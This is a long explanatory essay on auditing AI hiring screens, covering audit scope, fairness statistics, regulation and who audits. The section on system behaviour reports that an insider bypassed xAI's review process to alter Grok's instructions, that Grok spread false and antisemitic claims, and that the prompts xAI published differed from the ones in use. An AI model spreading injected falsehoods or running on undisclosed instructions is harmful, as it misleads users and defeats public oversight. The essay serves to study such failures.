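A record made afterwards can show that a vendor searched until it liked the answer, but it can show that this was wrong only if somebody had specified beforehand how the search would be done. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2016) addresses this with procedural regularity, the property that decisions follow "a pre-announced rule consistently applied in all cases". For machine learning, the important word is "pre-announced", because whoever runs the procedure has to fix it before seeing the results and so cannot shape it to favour one.

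The employer could meet this demand by fixing the model and the threshold for the year and applying both to everyone. If the recruiters raised the threshold to 0.7 in a busy month, they would break the rule, unless the rule had allowed for busy months from the start.

Training is harder because the vendor does not yet have a rule to announce, only a method of finding one. The vendor might commit in writing to training 20 models on records from 2019 to 2024, discarding any with an impact ratio below 0.8 on the test data, keeping the most accurate of the rest, and trying that one once on records the vendor has not used. Anyone could then recognise a twenty-first run as a breach. The vendor does not have to publish the plan, because cryptography lets it seal the document and later prove that it did not alter the plan.

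Such a plan may be too rigid for engineers, who may learn halfway through, for example, that a quarter of the records have the wrong dates. A sensible version would let engineers amend the plan up to the final test, provided they date and explain each change.

Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about fairness can still agree on a procedure. A union and an employer may never agree on what makes a screen fair, but both can check whether the vendor did what it said it would do. Kroll considers this one of the main uses of oversight.

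However, a system can faithfully follow a bad rule. If managers at earlier clients drove women out within a year, a vendor that follows every step of its plan will produce a screen that turns women away, even though it applies the same rule to every applicant. Kim (2017) made this objection to Kroll and his co-authors in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, arguing that constraints on the decision process cannot guarantee the absence of bias because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. Her objection seems decisive against the claim that regularity proves fairness. It is weaker against the narrower claim in *Accountable Algorithms* that regularity is the basis for investigating discrimination. An investigator who finds a low pass rate for women needs to know that the employer applied the rule under study to all of them. Kroll later distinguished whether a system follows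 the rules people set for it from whether those rules are right.

### When behaviour changes and the weights do not

A chatbot can go wrong even if the pipeline that produced its model was faultless. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The cause was in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot in plain language. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" was made to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Anyone who had audited the weights, the training code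 and the data on 13 May could have reported no problems. At best, they might have warned that the model would obey such an instruction.

xAI responded by publishing its system prompts. In July Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI again traced the trouble to its instructions and took a directive out. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that a sentence the company blamed, about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, did not appear anywhere in the history of the prompts it had published. The public had been reading a document about the system, and the system was running on something else.

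The prompt was only part of the cause in July. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their prompts, and that he was unsurprised by toxic output from a model first trained on unfiltered text from the internet. A different model might have given a milder response to the same instruction, so an auditor has to test the model and the prompt together. A prompt change could also affect the vendor's CV reader if it is built on a language model. If an engineer added "keep the summary under 100 words", the CV reader could drop every explanation of a career gap, and the scoring model would never receive those explanations.

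Anthropic makes the Claude models and runs them on several kinds of hardware. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate faults that made the models' answers worse in August and early September 2025. The company attributes all three to its infrastructure, and nobody had changed the instructions in any of these incidents.

The first fault began on 5 August, when software sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and two days later the share of misdirected requests reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Meanwhile, a second fault, a wrong setting on another group of servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into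 answers to English questions. The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. It sometimes removed the most likely next word from the options. This could depend on which calculations had run just before, and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

Anthropic's regular evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An outside auditor would also have struggled to detect them. When 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, an auditor who sent 100 test requests would have had a 45% chance of never reaching one of those servers, assuming each request was routed independently. The true chance was probably higher, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, which concentrated the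 problems among some users.

This weakens one argument for testing the model alone. Cen and Alur write that the results of querying an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how it would behave in practice. They rightly contrast this with human recruiters, who can behave differently when they are audited. But the guarantee holds only if the auditor's requests pass through the same instructions, software and servers as everyone else's, and only for the time of the test.

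An auditor who examines the deployed system also examines its threshold, prompt, filters and hardware, and can measure what happened to actual applicants. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools. According to Cen and Alur, the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the entire decision process around it, or some part of that process. Suppose an employer's screen passes 50% of men and 42% of women at a threshold of 0.6, but 30% of men and 21% of women at 0.7. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.84 at the first threshold and 0.70 at the second. The vendor could truthfully report a good result at 0.6 while the recruiters were using 0.7.

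### The organisation behind the system

An auditor can find out who is able to change a system's instructions only by examining the company that runs it. In May 2025, somebody changed Grok's instructions at three in the morning. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that xAI said the person had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, but did not disclose who was responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) describes an earlier incident in February, when Grok briefly censored sources which said that Musk and President Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed through an unapproved change. After the May incident, the company promised stricter review and a team to watch for problems around the clock. An auditor who examined only Grok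 in June might have found every instruction in order, but would have missed the company's weak control over who could change them.

Brundage and colleagues argue that audits of leading AI developers should treat the whole company as the most important level of analysis. They worry mainly about what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the part she examined but wrong about the overall risk. She may inspect a safe flagship product when the company also runs an internal model with wider permissions. She may find each component safe when the assembled system is not, or test the security of the public service when the model's weights are stored on a poorly secured server. A vendor of hiring software could cause the same error unintentionally by showing an auditor its newest model when an employer still uses a variant from two years ago.

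A forum may also choose the company because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, it can pay and explain. But an audit of the organisation cannot replace the other audits. A vendor may keep excellent minutes and strict access controls and still have a model that rejects carers. Kroll notes that many organisations have suffered data breaches after being certified as following best practice. A finding that a company is well governed is also very hard to refute, which should make a regulator suspicious of it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state their assumptions when they draw conclusions about a company from one of its parts, but they do not propose dropping tests of models and systems.

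### Where regulators and legislators have placed the duty

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has issued orders that cover models as well as the data used to build them. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about facial recognition and used their pictures to develop it. The order required the company to delete the models and algorithms built with those pictures, as well as data it should not have kept. The Commission had included similar terms in its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested Facebook data. It used them again in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data without their parents' permission, and in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in its shops.

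The reasoning is that a company that deletes the data but keeps the model still has most of what it wanted from the data. The Commission does not have to show that the model is inaccurate or unfair, so if the vendor had obtained its employment records unlawfully, an order could cover even a screening model that treated everyone well. To comply, a vendor needs lineage records that show which models came from which data. Without them, it cannot carry out the order or prove that it did. The remedy is also blunt, since a small vendor might lose its only product while a large one could retrain on lawful data within a week using the same code. Most of these orders came from settlements, so courts have had little chance to test them.

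The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for systems and models. According to its preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act lists software that filters job applications as a high-risk use. The software's provider must manage risks, govern the training data, keep technical documentation and design the system to produce logs. Cen and Alur note that such a system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on the market and another whenever somebody substantially modifies it. The employer, as the "deployer", has its own duties, including human oversight.

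A different chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as the language model that the CV reader may be built on. Providers must document these models, inform the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training content. Stricter duties, including evaluations and incident reports, apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". As the Center for Data Innovation points out, the Act defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. It also lets the European Commission amend the thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve.

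This division suits the call centre fairly well. The language model company answers for its model, the vendor for the screening system and the employer for how it uses the system. The vendor's own scoring model, a small one trained on tables, has no chapter of its own, and the vendor answers for it as part of the system. The division is less certain where one company relies on another, because the vendor cannot inspect the language model and depends on what the language model company chooses to tell it.

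Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would make the developer the main object of regulation for the most advanced AI. As an illustration, they suggest a law that covers any company spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They argue against triggers based on the model, such as the one in SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and which the governor vetoed in 2024. The argument for a compute threshold is practical. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes training compute as relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and as strongly correlated with capability for a given type of model.

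Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the correlation is weakening. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, even though it almost certainly fell below the limit. Measuring compute also requires somebody to decide whether to count a run that crashed and restarted, or the computing used to generate artificial training data. A law that named dangerous properties directly would give developers a reason not to look for them. Some risks, such as a stolen algorithm or an employee who sabotages the safety systems, have nothing to do with any one model.

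Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of process can make a safe product dangerous overnight, and contrast both with drug makers, whose pills do not usually become riskier after they leave the factory. The Grok incidents support the comparison with banks, since the actions of someone inside xAI changed its product overnight. However, spending is also a proxy, and a rule based on it would miss a cheap but dangerous model from a small company. Their argument is also less independent of the one in *Frontier AI Auditing* than it looks, because both are listed as authors on that paper.

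The proposal would not help the rejected applicant. It leaves out what Ball and Ramakrishnan call narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and a screening vendor would fall far below a $1 billion threshold. They are also wary of regulating uses. They criticise a Texas bill, HB 1709, under which an employer might have needed an impact assessment merely to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. That is a good objection to a loose definition of "decision", but a weak one to making an employer answer for software that rejects thousands of people whose applications nobody reads. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that assessments could be reasonable for loans and health insurance claims.

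Legislators have begun to combine the triggers. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Three American states now have laws on safety frameworks for frontier AI, according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Lawfare reports that in 2026 the US executive branch was considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind every frontier developer. This would again attach the duty to the company.

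### Matching the claim to the object

The applicant's lawyer, the union and the regulator may each need a different object, because each wants to establish something different. The table lists the smallest object that is enough to settle each kind of claim, with the call centre as the example.

| Kind of claim | Example | Object to examine | Evidence that would not settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of one person | "We scored her complete CV with the model and threshold in force that day." | The single decision: inputs, score, threshold, versions | Average pass rates |
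| Behaviour of a fixed model | "In version 3, a two-year career gap lowers no score by more than 0.02." | The model | The training code, or a test of version 2 |
| Aim of the training | "We trained the model to predict only who stays for a year." | The training code | A high accuracy figure |
| Origin of the data | "We had permission to use every employment record." | The data, with records of their source and of every model built on them | A fair pass rate |
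| Choice of model | "We trained 20 candidates and kept the most accurate one that passed the fairness test." | The training pipeline, including the log of every run | A successful rebuild of the chosen model |
| Results in use | "In 2026 women passed at no less than 80% of the rate for men." | The deployed system, over the whole year | A test of the model at a threshold the employer did not use |
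| Control over changes | "Nobody can alter the threshold or the instructions without a second person's approval." | The organisation | A clean test of today's system |

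## Turning a promise into a claim that can be tested

The vendor claims in its brochure that its tool is fair. No evidence could refute this claim, because the vendor can decide what "fair" means after seeing the results. An auditor has to get the vendor to agree to a more exact claim before anyone counts who passed.

### Rewriting "our tool is fair"

The first problem is the phrase "our tool", because the vendor has sold several versions and each client sets its own threshold. The sentence becomes "version 3.2, at a threshold of 0.6, is fair". Sometimes even a version number is too vague. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu ran a language model on the same records at the same threshold, first with full-precision arithmetic and then in a compressed number format that companies use to reduce computation. The compressed version selected 54% of people instead of 45%. The gap between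 the sexes fell from 5.7 percentage points to 4.2, which turned a fail into a pass because the limit was 5. The pass disappeared when Zhang and Chu compared the two versions at the same number of people selected, and they don't conclude that compression made the model fairer. No number format changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule. If the vendor's CV reader is built on a language model, the claim should still name the format.

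The claim must also specify a population. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) defines a fairness gap as a property of a model and a population together. A model that treats carers badly will show almost no gap in a population with hardly any carers. The claim therefore has to cover people who apply to this employer's call centres, and it needs dates because next year's applicants may differ.

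The groups here are women and men, as applicants describe themselves on the form. Where there are more than two groups, Ajarra and Basu take the largest difference between any pair, which stops a vendor from reporting only the pair that looks best. The measure is the impact ratio, and the limit is 0.8. The vendor and the auditor also have to agree how much uncertainty they will tolerate. The usual tool is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The finished claim might read:

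> Among people who apply to this employer's call centres in 2026 and state their sex, version 3.2, at a threshold of 0.6, passes women at no less than 0.8 times the rate for men. The vendor will consider this claim shown only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio is above 0.8.

The second sentence determines which side uncertainty counts against. A vendor would prefer a version in which the claim stands until the whole interval is below 0.8. With few applicants the interval is wide, so the same figures can fail the original version and pass the vendor's.

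### Claims about data and about process

"Not trained on applicants' photographs" has gaps, though it sounds more exact than "fair". A photograph may be embedded in a CV file. An earlier program may have turned video interviews into an "enthusiasm" score, so the training table contains numbers derived from images but no images. The language model behind the CV reader may have been trained on millions of photographs that the vendor never saw. A better version is: "No image that an applicant sent to any client, and no value calculated from one, was in the data used to train or choose the scoring model in version 3.2." This version names the scoring model to make clear that it does not cover the language model.

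Testing the model's outputs can't establish such a claim, because a model trained with photographs might give everyone the same scores as one trained without them. The auditor needs the training files, a record of where each column came from and the code that loaded them. The vendor can also supply a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Zhang and Chu checked hashes of every array of weights and inputs before each run. Matching hashes show that the auditor has the listed files, but not that the list is complete. One photograph in the training folder would refute the claim, but confirming it depends on how far the auditor trusts the records.

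A vendor can truthfully say "tested before release" even if its product failed the only test it ran. The vendor could instead say: "Before releasing version 3.2 on 2 March 2026, we measured its impact ratio on last year's applicants under a plan dated 1 February, and we would have withheld it at any ratio below 0.8." The evidence for this claim is the dated plan, the complete results and the release decision, with the name of whoever could have stopped the release. When reporting the results, the vendor could follow Zhang and Chu, who label each analysis as planned before any of the runs, planned after seeing earlier results, or thought of afterwards.

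### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a company that required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that such requirements could violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact. In 1978, four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures to help employers apply the law. The guidelines include the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for comparing two groups' selection rates. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to examine the procedure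 more closely, but does not by itself prove discrimination.

A court looks at more than the ratio. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out three steps. The complainant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the complainant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt. For a screening model, the log of rejected candidate models could supply that alternative. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, treats the second step as central in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), arguing that the test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

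The same Office of Legal Counsel opinion, which the Justice Department issued in June 2026, called the guidelines unconstitutional. Its main argument is that employers who fear liability for a statistical gap will hire by race to close it. Under the opinion's approach, selection procedures would be presumed job-related, and the employer would need to show only a rational business purpose. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC then planned to rescind the interpretive part of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Title VII is unchanged, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring claims under it. New York City's bias audit law also uses impact ratios. The measure is therefore likely to stay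 in use even if the federal guidelines no longer include it, but an American employer can no longer assume that a federal agency will act on a ratio of 0.7.

### The screen in numbers

Suppose that 1,000 people have applied since the employer installed version 3.2. The screen passed 100 of 400 women and 198 of 600 men. Write p₁ and n₁ for the women's pass rate and number, and p₂ and n₂ for the men's. Then p₁ is 25%, p₂ is 33%, and the impact ratio R is

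R = p₁ / p₂ = 0.25 / 0.33 = 0.76

One question is whether the gap could be luck. If the screen really passed women and men at the same rate, the best estimate of that rate would be the overall one, p = 298/1,000. The standard test divides the gap by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)] = 0.08 / 0.0295 = 2.7

If there were no real difference, about 0.7% of samples would produce a z at least this far from zero in either direction. The difference is therefore statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

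The claim, however, was that the ratio is at least 0.8, and a ratio can be below 1 without being below 0.8. Ratios behave better statistically on a logarithmic scale, so the interval is calculated there and converted back:

ln R ± 1.96 × √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)] = −0.278 ± 0.204

This gives a range from about 0.62 to 0.93. The data are good evidence that the screen passes women less often, but they don't show whether it falls short of four-fifths, so the vendor's claim is neither established nor refuted.

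The interval matters because the claim is about how the screen treats applicants of this kind, and these 1,000 are only a sample of them. If the vendor had claimed only that these particular women passed at 80% of the men's rate, the ratio of 0.76 would be enough to show that the claim was false.

To find how many applicants would settle the matter at these rates, set the upper end of the interval to 0.8 and solve for the total N, keeping 40% women:

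N = [1.96 / ln(0.8/R)]² × [(1 − p₁)/(0.4p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(0.6p₂)] ≈ 14,000

Collecting 14,000 applications at 5,000 a year would take nearly three years, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. Even with a sample that large, if the true rates are 25% and 33%, the interval would exclude 0.8 only about half the time, because the measured ratio varies from sample to sample. The auditor needs nearly 29,000 applications for an 80% chance of excluding 0.8.

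This is difficult mostly because 0.76 is so close to 0.8. If women passed at 29.7% and men at 33%, a ratio of 0.9, the same calculation shows that about 2,600 applicants would be enough to put the whole interval above 0.8. A vendor with that ratio could show that its screen meets the 0.8 threshold in about six months.

Significance and the four-fifths rule can also disagree the other way round. If 27% of 10,000 women and 30% of 10,000 men pass, the ratio is 0.9, which satisfies the rule, but the difference is statistically significant (z = 4.7). If one of five women and two of five men pass, the ratio is 0.5, but one more successful woman would raise it to 1. An auditor should report the rates, the ratio and the interval together.

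### Why a good ratio doesn't prove fairness

Choosing employees by coin toss would pass the four-fifths rule. The guidelines require an employer to show that a procedure predicts job performance if it has an adverse impact, but not otherwise, so an employer using a coin toss would not have to show that it predicts performance.

The impact ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts passes or rejections. If a screen passes 96% of men and 78% of women, the ratio of pass rates is 0.81, but the screen rejects women at more than five times the rate of men (22% against 4%). The ratio also depends on which stage the auditor examines. If a screen and the interview after it each have a ratio of 0.85, women have 0.72 times men's chance of a job.

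Another type of measure looks at the screen's mistakes. Equal opportunity, in the technical sense, compares how often the screen passes the men and the women it should pass. Suppose 30% of applicants of each sex would stay in the job for a year, or 120 of the 400 women and 180 of the 600 men. A screen could pass exactly 120 women and 180 men, giving an impact ratio of 1. But if those it passed included 144 of the men who would have stayed and only 60 of the women, it would have passed 80% of the suitable men and 50% of the suitable women. The other 60 women it passed would leave within the year, and the employer might conclude that women make poor recruits.

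Real models show this pattern. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) trained small networks on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000. They trained one to give men and women positive predictions at similar rates, and its overall gap was 0.4 percentage points. Among people who did earn more than $50,000, the gap was 32 points. Another model, on Californian records, had an overall gap of 8 points and almost none among the high earners. With a tolerance of 5 points, each model is fair by one measure and unfair by the other.

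The error-based measure more closely matches the complaint of a qualified woman whom the screen rejected, but it is much harder to check because the employer has no outcome data for the people it rejected. To collect some, it could interview, and sometimes hire, a random sample of applicants who scored below 0.6. Few employers would volunteer to do this, so the impact ratio is often the only figure an auditor can calculate for all applicants.

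### Audits that stop when the evidence suffices

An auditor who must wait for 14,000 applications will want to look at the results earlier. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) points out that Cen and Alur's tests assume she fixed the sample size beforehand. If she runs the z test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant gap, her chance of accusing a screen that treats both groups alike rises from 5% to about 19%, because each test is another chance for a random gap to look significant.

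Sequential tests allow for repeated looking. One kind works like a bet, and *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) uses it to check whether customers of a paid AI service receive the computing effort they pay for. The same bet works at the call centre. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and draws applicants in random pairs, a woman and a man. Before looking at each pair she stakes a fraction f of her money on the man doing better. If he passes and the woman fails, X is +1 and she wins the stake. If the woman passes and he fails, X is −1 and she loses it. If both pass or both fail, X is 0 and nothing changes. After n pairs she has

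(1 + fX₁) × (1 + fX₂) × … × (1 + fXₙ)

If the screen passes women and men at equal rates, +1 and −1 are equally likely and her money doesn't grow on average, whatever she stakes. The chance that it ever reaches 20 units is then at most 5%, so she can check after every pair and stop when she reaches 20 without raising her risk of a false accusation above 5%. At pass rates of 25% and 33% and a stake of 0.2, reaching 20 units would take about 400 pairs on average. She doesn't know the best stake in advance, so the method divides her starting unit among many stakes and adds up the results. Testing for a ratio of 0.8 instead of equal rates requires different odds.

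Pitsiorlas and colleagues built a sequential audit around a tolerance, which is closer to what a regulator needs. It tests the claim that the rates for men and women differ by no more than 5 percentage points. After each query, the auditor finds the pair of rates more than 5 points apart that best fits the decisions so far, and the best-fitting pair within 5 points. She reports a violation if the first pair fits 16 times as well as the second, and accepts the claim if the second fits nearly 5 times as well as the first. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before she runs out of people to test, the audit is inconclusive.

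Each audit ran 20 times. For a model with a gap of 17 points, the auditor detected the violation every time, after an average of 191 queries, although the number varied widely between runs. A fixed audit used all 4,000 queries. For a model with a gap of 9 points, the average was 2,349 queries, and 5 of the 20 audits were inconclusive. For an error-rate gap of 7.5 points, 16 of the 20 were inconclusive.

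The fixed audit got that last case right every time, but the comparison favors it because it queried all 3,362 high-income people in the test pool, and the study defined the right answer as the gap among exactly those people. Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim that the sequential audit's stopping limits guarantee particular error rates, and 2 of 20 sequential audits ruled against a model even though its error-rate gap was under 1 point.

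This kind of audit could expose a badly skewed screen at the call centre in weeks. It would do little for a ratio of 0.76 against a limit of 0.8, because there is too little information to distinguish the two and no stopping rule can add more.

### How a test can mislead

Someone who has seen the results can often find a grouping that passes the test. Suppose a screen passes 120 of 400 applicants in one ethnic group, 45 of 200 in a second and 36 of 100 in a third. The rates are 30%, 22.5% and 36%, and the lowest is 0.63 of the highest. If the two smaller groups are merged into "other", their joint rate is 27%, or 0.9 of the first group's. Merging can be honest, since a group of eight people is too small to support a conclusion. The remedy is to write down the groups and a minimum size before scoring anyone. A reader should be suspicious of categories that differ from those in last year's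 report or on the application form.

Missing records can do as much damage, even when no one intends it. Suppose another 100 people apply without stating their sex, and 30 of them pass. If those 30 were all women and the 70 who failed were all men, women would have passed at 1.02 times the men's rate. If the reverse were true, the figure would be 0.59. Neither extreme is likely, but a report that leaves these people out without saying so hides a range that runs from a large disparity to none. The report should give their number and pass rate. The problem may get worse in the United States, where the EEOC has also proposed ending the guidelines' requirement to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity. The National Law Review advises employers to keep the records anyway, since they may need them to defend against a claim.

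The applicants in a vendor's test data can differ from the people who apply to a particular employer. A model might pass 40% of applicants with call-centre experience and 20% of those without, regardless of sex. If equal shares of the women and men in the test data have experience, the impact ratio is 1. But if 25% of the women and 65% of the men who apply to this employer have experience, the model passes 25% of the women and 33% of the men. Those are the rates that gave the impact ratio of 0.76, even though the ratio on the test data was 1. An auditor can catch this by comparing the make-up of the test data with that of the applicants, field by field, and then measuring the ratio on the applicants themselves.

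The hardest fault to see from outside is reporting only one of many tests. An auditor can look at sex, race, age and disability, at several thresholds and by several measures, and soon has dozens of results. *Same Model, Different People* cites research in which such choices gave one model very different fairness scores, so a vendor can look for a flattering score and a critic for a damning one. Ten independent tests of a screen that is fair on all ten counts have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant gap at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, a gap then needs a z above 2.81 to be significant. The call centre's gap between women and men, with a z of 2.7, is significant if sex was the only thing the auditor tested but falls just short if it was one of ten tests, so the report has to list every test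 she ran.

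## Choosing who audits

An auditor who lists every test she ran will sometimes have to report that the product failed. How easily she can report that depends on who pays her, who decided what she would examine and who can publish the result. In the call centre's case, the vendor could use its own staff or hire an outside firm. A state could keep a register of auditors and make the vendor pick from it. A regulator could send its own examiners, and an academic or a journalist could test the screen without being invited.

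| Auditor | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who can publish | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The company itself | Its managers | Its managers | Staff can fix the fault before release, and managers can overrule them |
| Firm hired by the developer | The developer | The contract, above any legal minimum | Usually the developer | The developer can fix the fault or hire another firm next year |
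| State-registered auditor | Usually still the developer | The law and the contract | Whoever the law names | As above, but the state can remove a dishonest auditor from the register |
| Regulator | Taxpayers, or fees on the industry | The regulator, within its legal powers | The regulator, apart from confidential material | Orders, fines or a court case |
| Academics, journalists, campaigners | Universities, grants, readers | The outsiders, as far as their data allow | The outsiders | Bad publicity, and perhaps a regulator or a lawsuit |

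A statute or contract can change almost any of these entries, and much of the argument about independence is over which ones to change.

### Money, scope and the right to publish

Internal teams know the system best and can catch a fault before it affects anyone. They can also be candid about faults. In 2021 Twitter's machine learning ethics team tested the program that cropped photographs in users' feeds and published its finding that the program favoured white people over Black people and women over men. The company largely stopped automatic cropping. In November 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off nearly the whole team.

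Outside assessors could have fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). But a firm hired by the vendor still has a conflict, because it wants to be hired again. Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Under the old arrangement, auditors had tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The new arrangement greatly reduced false passes, and the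 factories then cut their emissions.

A regulator could organise audits of hiring software in the same way, with vendors paying into a fund. Checking the auditors would take more preparation. An inspector can return to a chimney and measure its emissions again, but she can repeat a bias audit only if the first auditor kept the applications, the scores and the applicants' answers about sex and race.

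The history of pymetrics suggests that an audit's scope and the right to publish its findings matter, as well as who pays for it. The company paid for the audit that Kun describes, in which researchers inspected seven models and supported its claim to have constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. By contrast, the agreement for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) gave pymetrics no power to edit, restrict or veto the research, and the researchers obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

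Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio separately for each position, as American employment guidelines do, and counted adverse impact where a position failed the rule and the gap was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 17.6% had adverse impact against them, or 10.6% after a correction for the number of tests. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to positions in that 10.6%.

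Both studies can be right, because a model that satisfied a constraint on its training data can still produce a gap among the people who later apply. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of payment, since the second study also had far more data, but it does show how much a narrow scope can leave out. The later study is also limited, because only 40% of applicants stated their race. Its figures may not carry over to software that reads CVs, since pymetrics assessed people through online games.

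Access also depended on the vendor's goodwill. Bommasani and colleagues signed non-disclosure agreements covering company secrets, and their access ended on 31 December 2025. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider making access compulsory. The worry seems fair, since vendors that expect a bad result have the most reason to refuse.

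### New York City's Local Law 144

The bias audit law that the New York City Council passed as *Int. No. 1894-A* (2021) covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assists or replaces" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require employers to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted the detailed rules in April 2023 and set 5 July as the start of enforcement, according to Perkins Coie's *New York City Adopts Final Rules* (2023).

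If the call centre were in New York, the employer could not use the screening model unless an independent auditor had tested it within the previous year. The employer would have to post a summary of the results on its website, with the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool on applicants who live in the city, it would have to tell them about this use and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. An applicant could ask for another selection process, but the law's text does not require the employer to agree. She could also ask in writing what data the tool collects, where they come from and how long the employer keeps them, and the employer would have to answer within 30 days.

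The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The law doesn't require these calculations for age or disability, nor does it require the auditor to check whether the scores predict job performance.

The city's rules bar anyone from auditing a tool they helped build, distribute or use. Auditors also may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either, but the employer or vendor can still choose and pay them. A vendor can commission one audit and share it with all its clients, though each employer remains responsible for having one.

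JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that the city's published guidance does not require employers to act on an audit's result. The call centre could post a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still comply. That would be unwise, because the law does not limit applicants' right to sue, and the published figure could help them under the state's human rights law.

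Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a new violation. Using an unaudited tool every day for a year would cost an employer between about $182,000 and $546,500, not counting penalties for failing to notify candidates. That amount would matter to a small company but might not to a bank that hires thousands of people a year, and either would be penalized only if someone detected the violation.

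### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Student investigators working on *Null Compliance* searched for the documents the law requires, as a job applicant might. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 (under 5%) had posted a bias audit and 13 had posted the notice to candidates.

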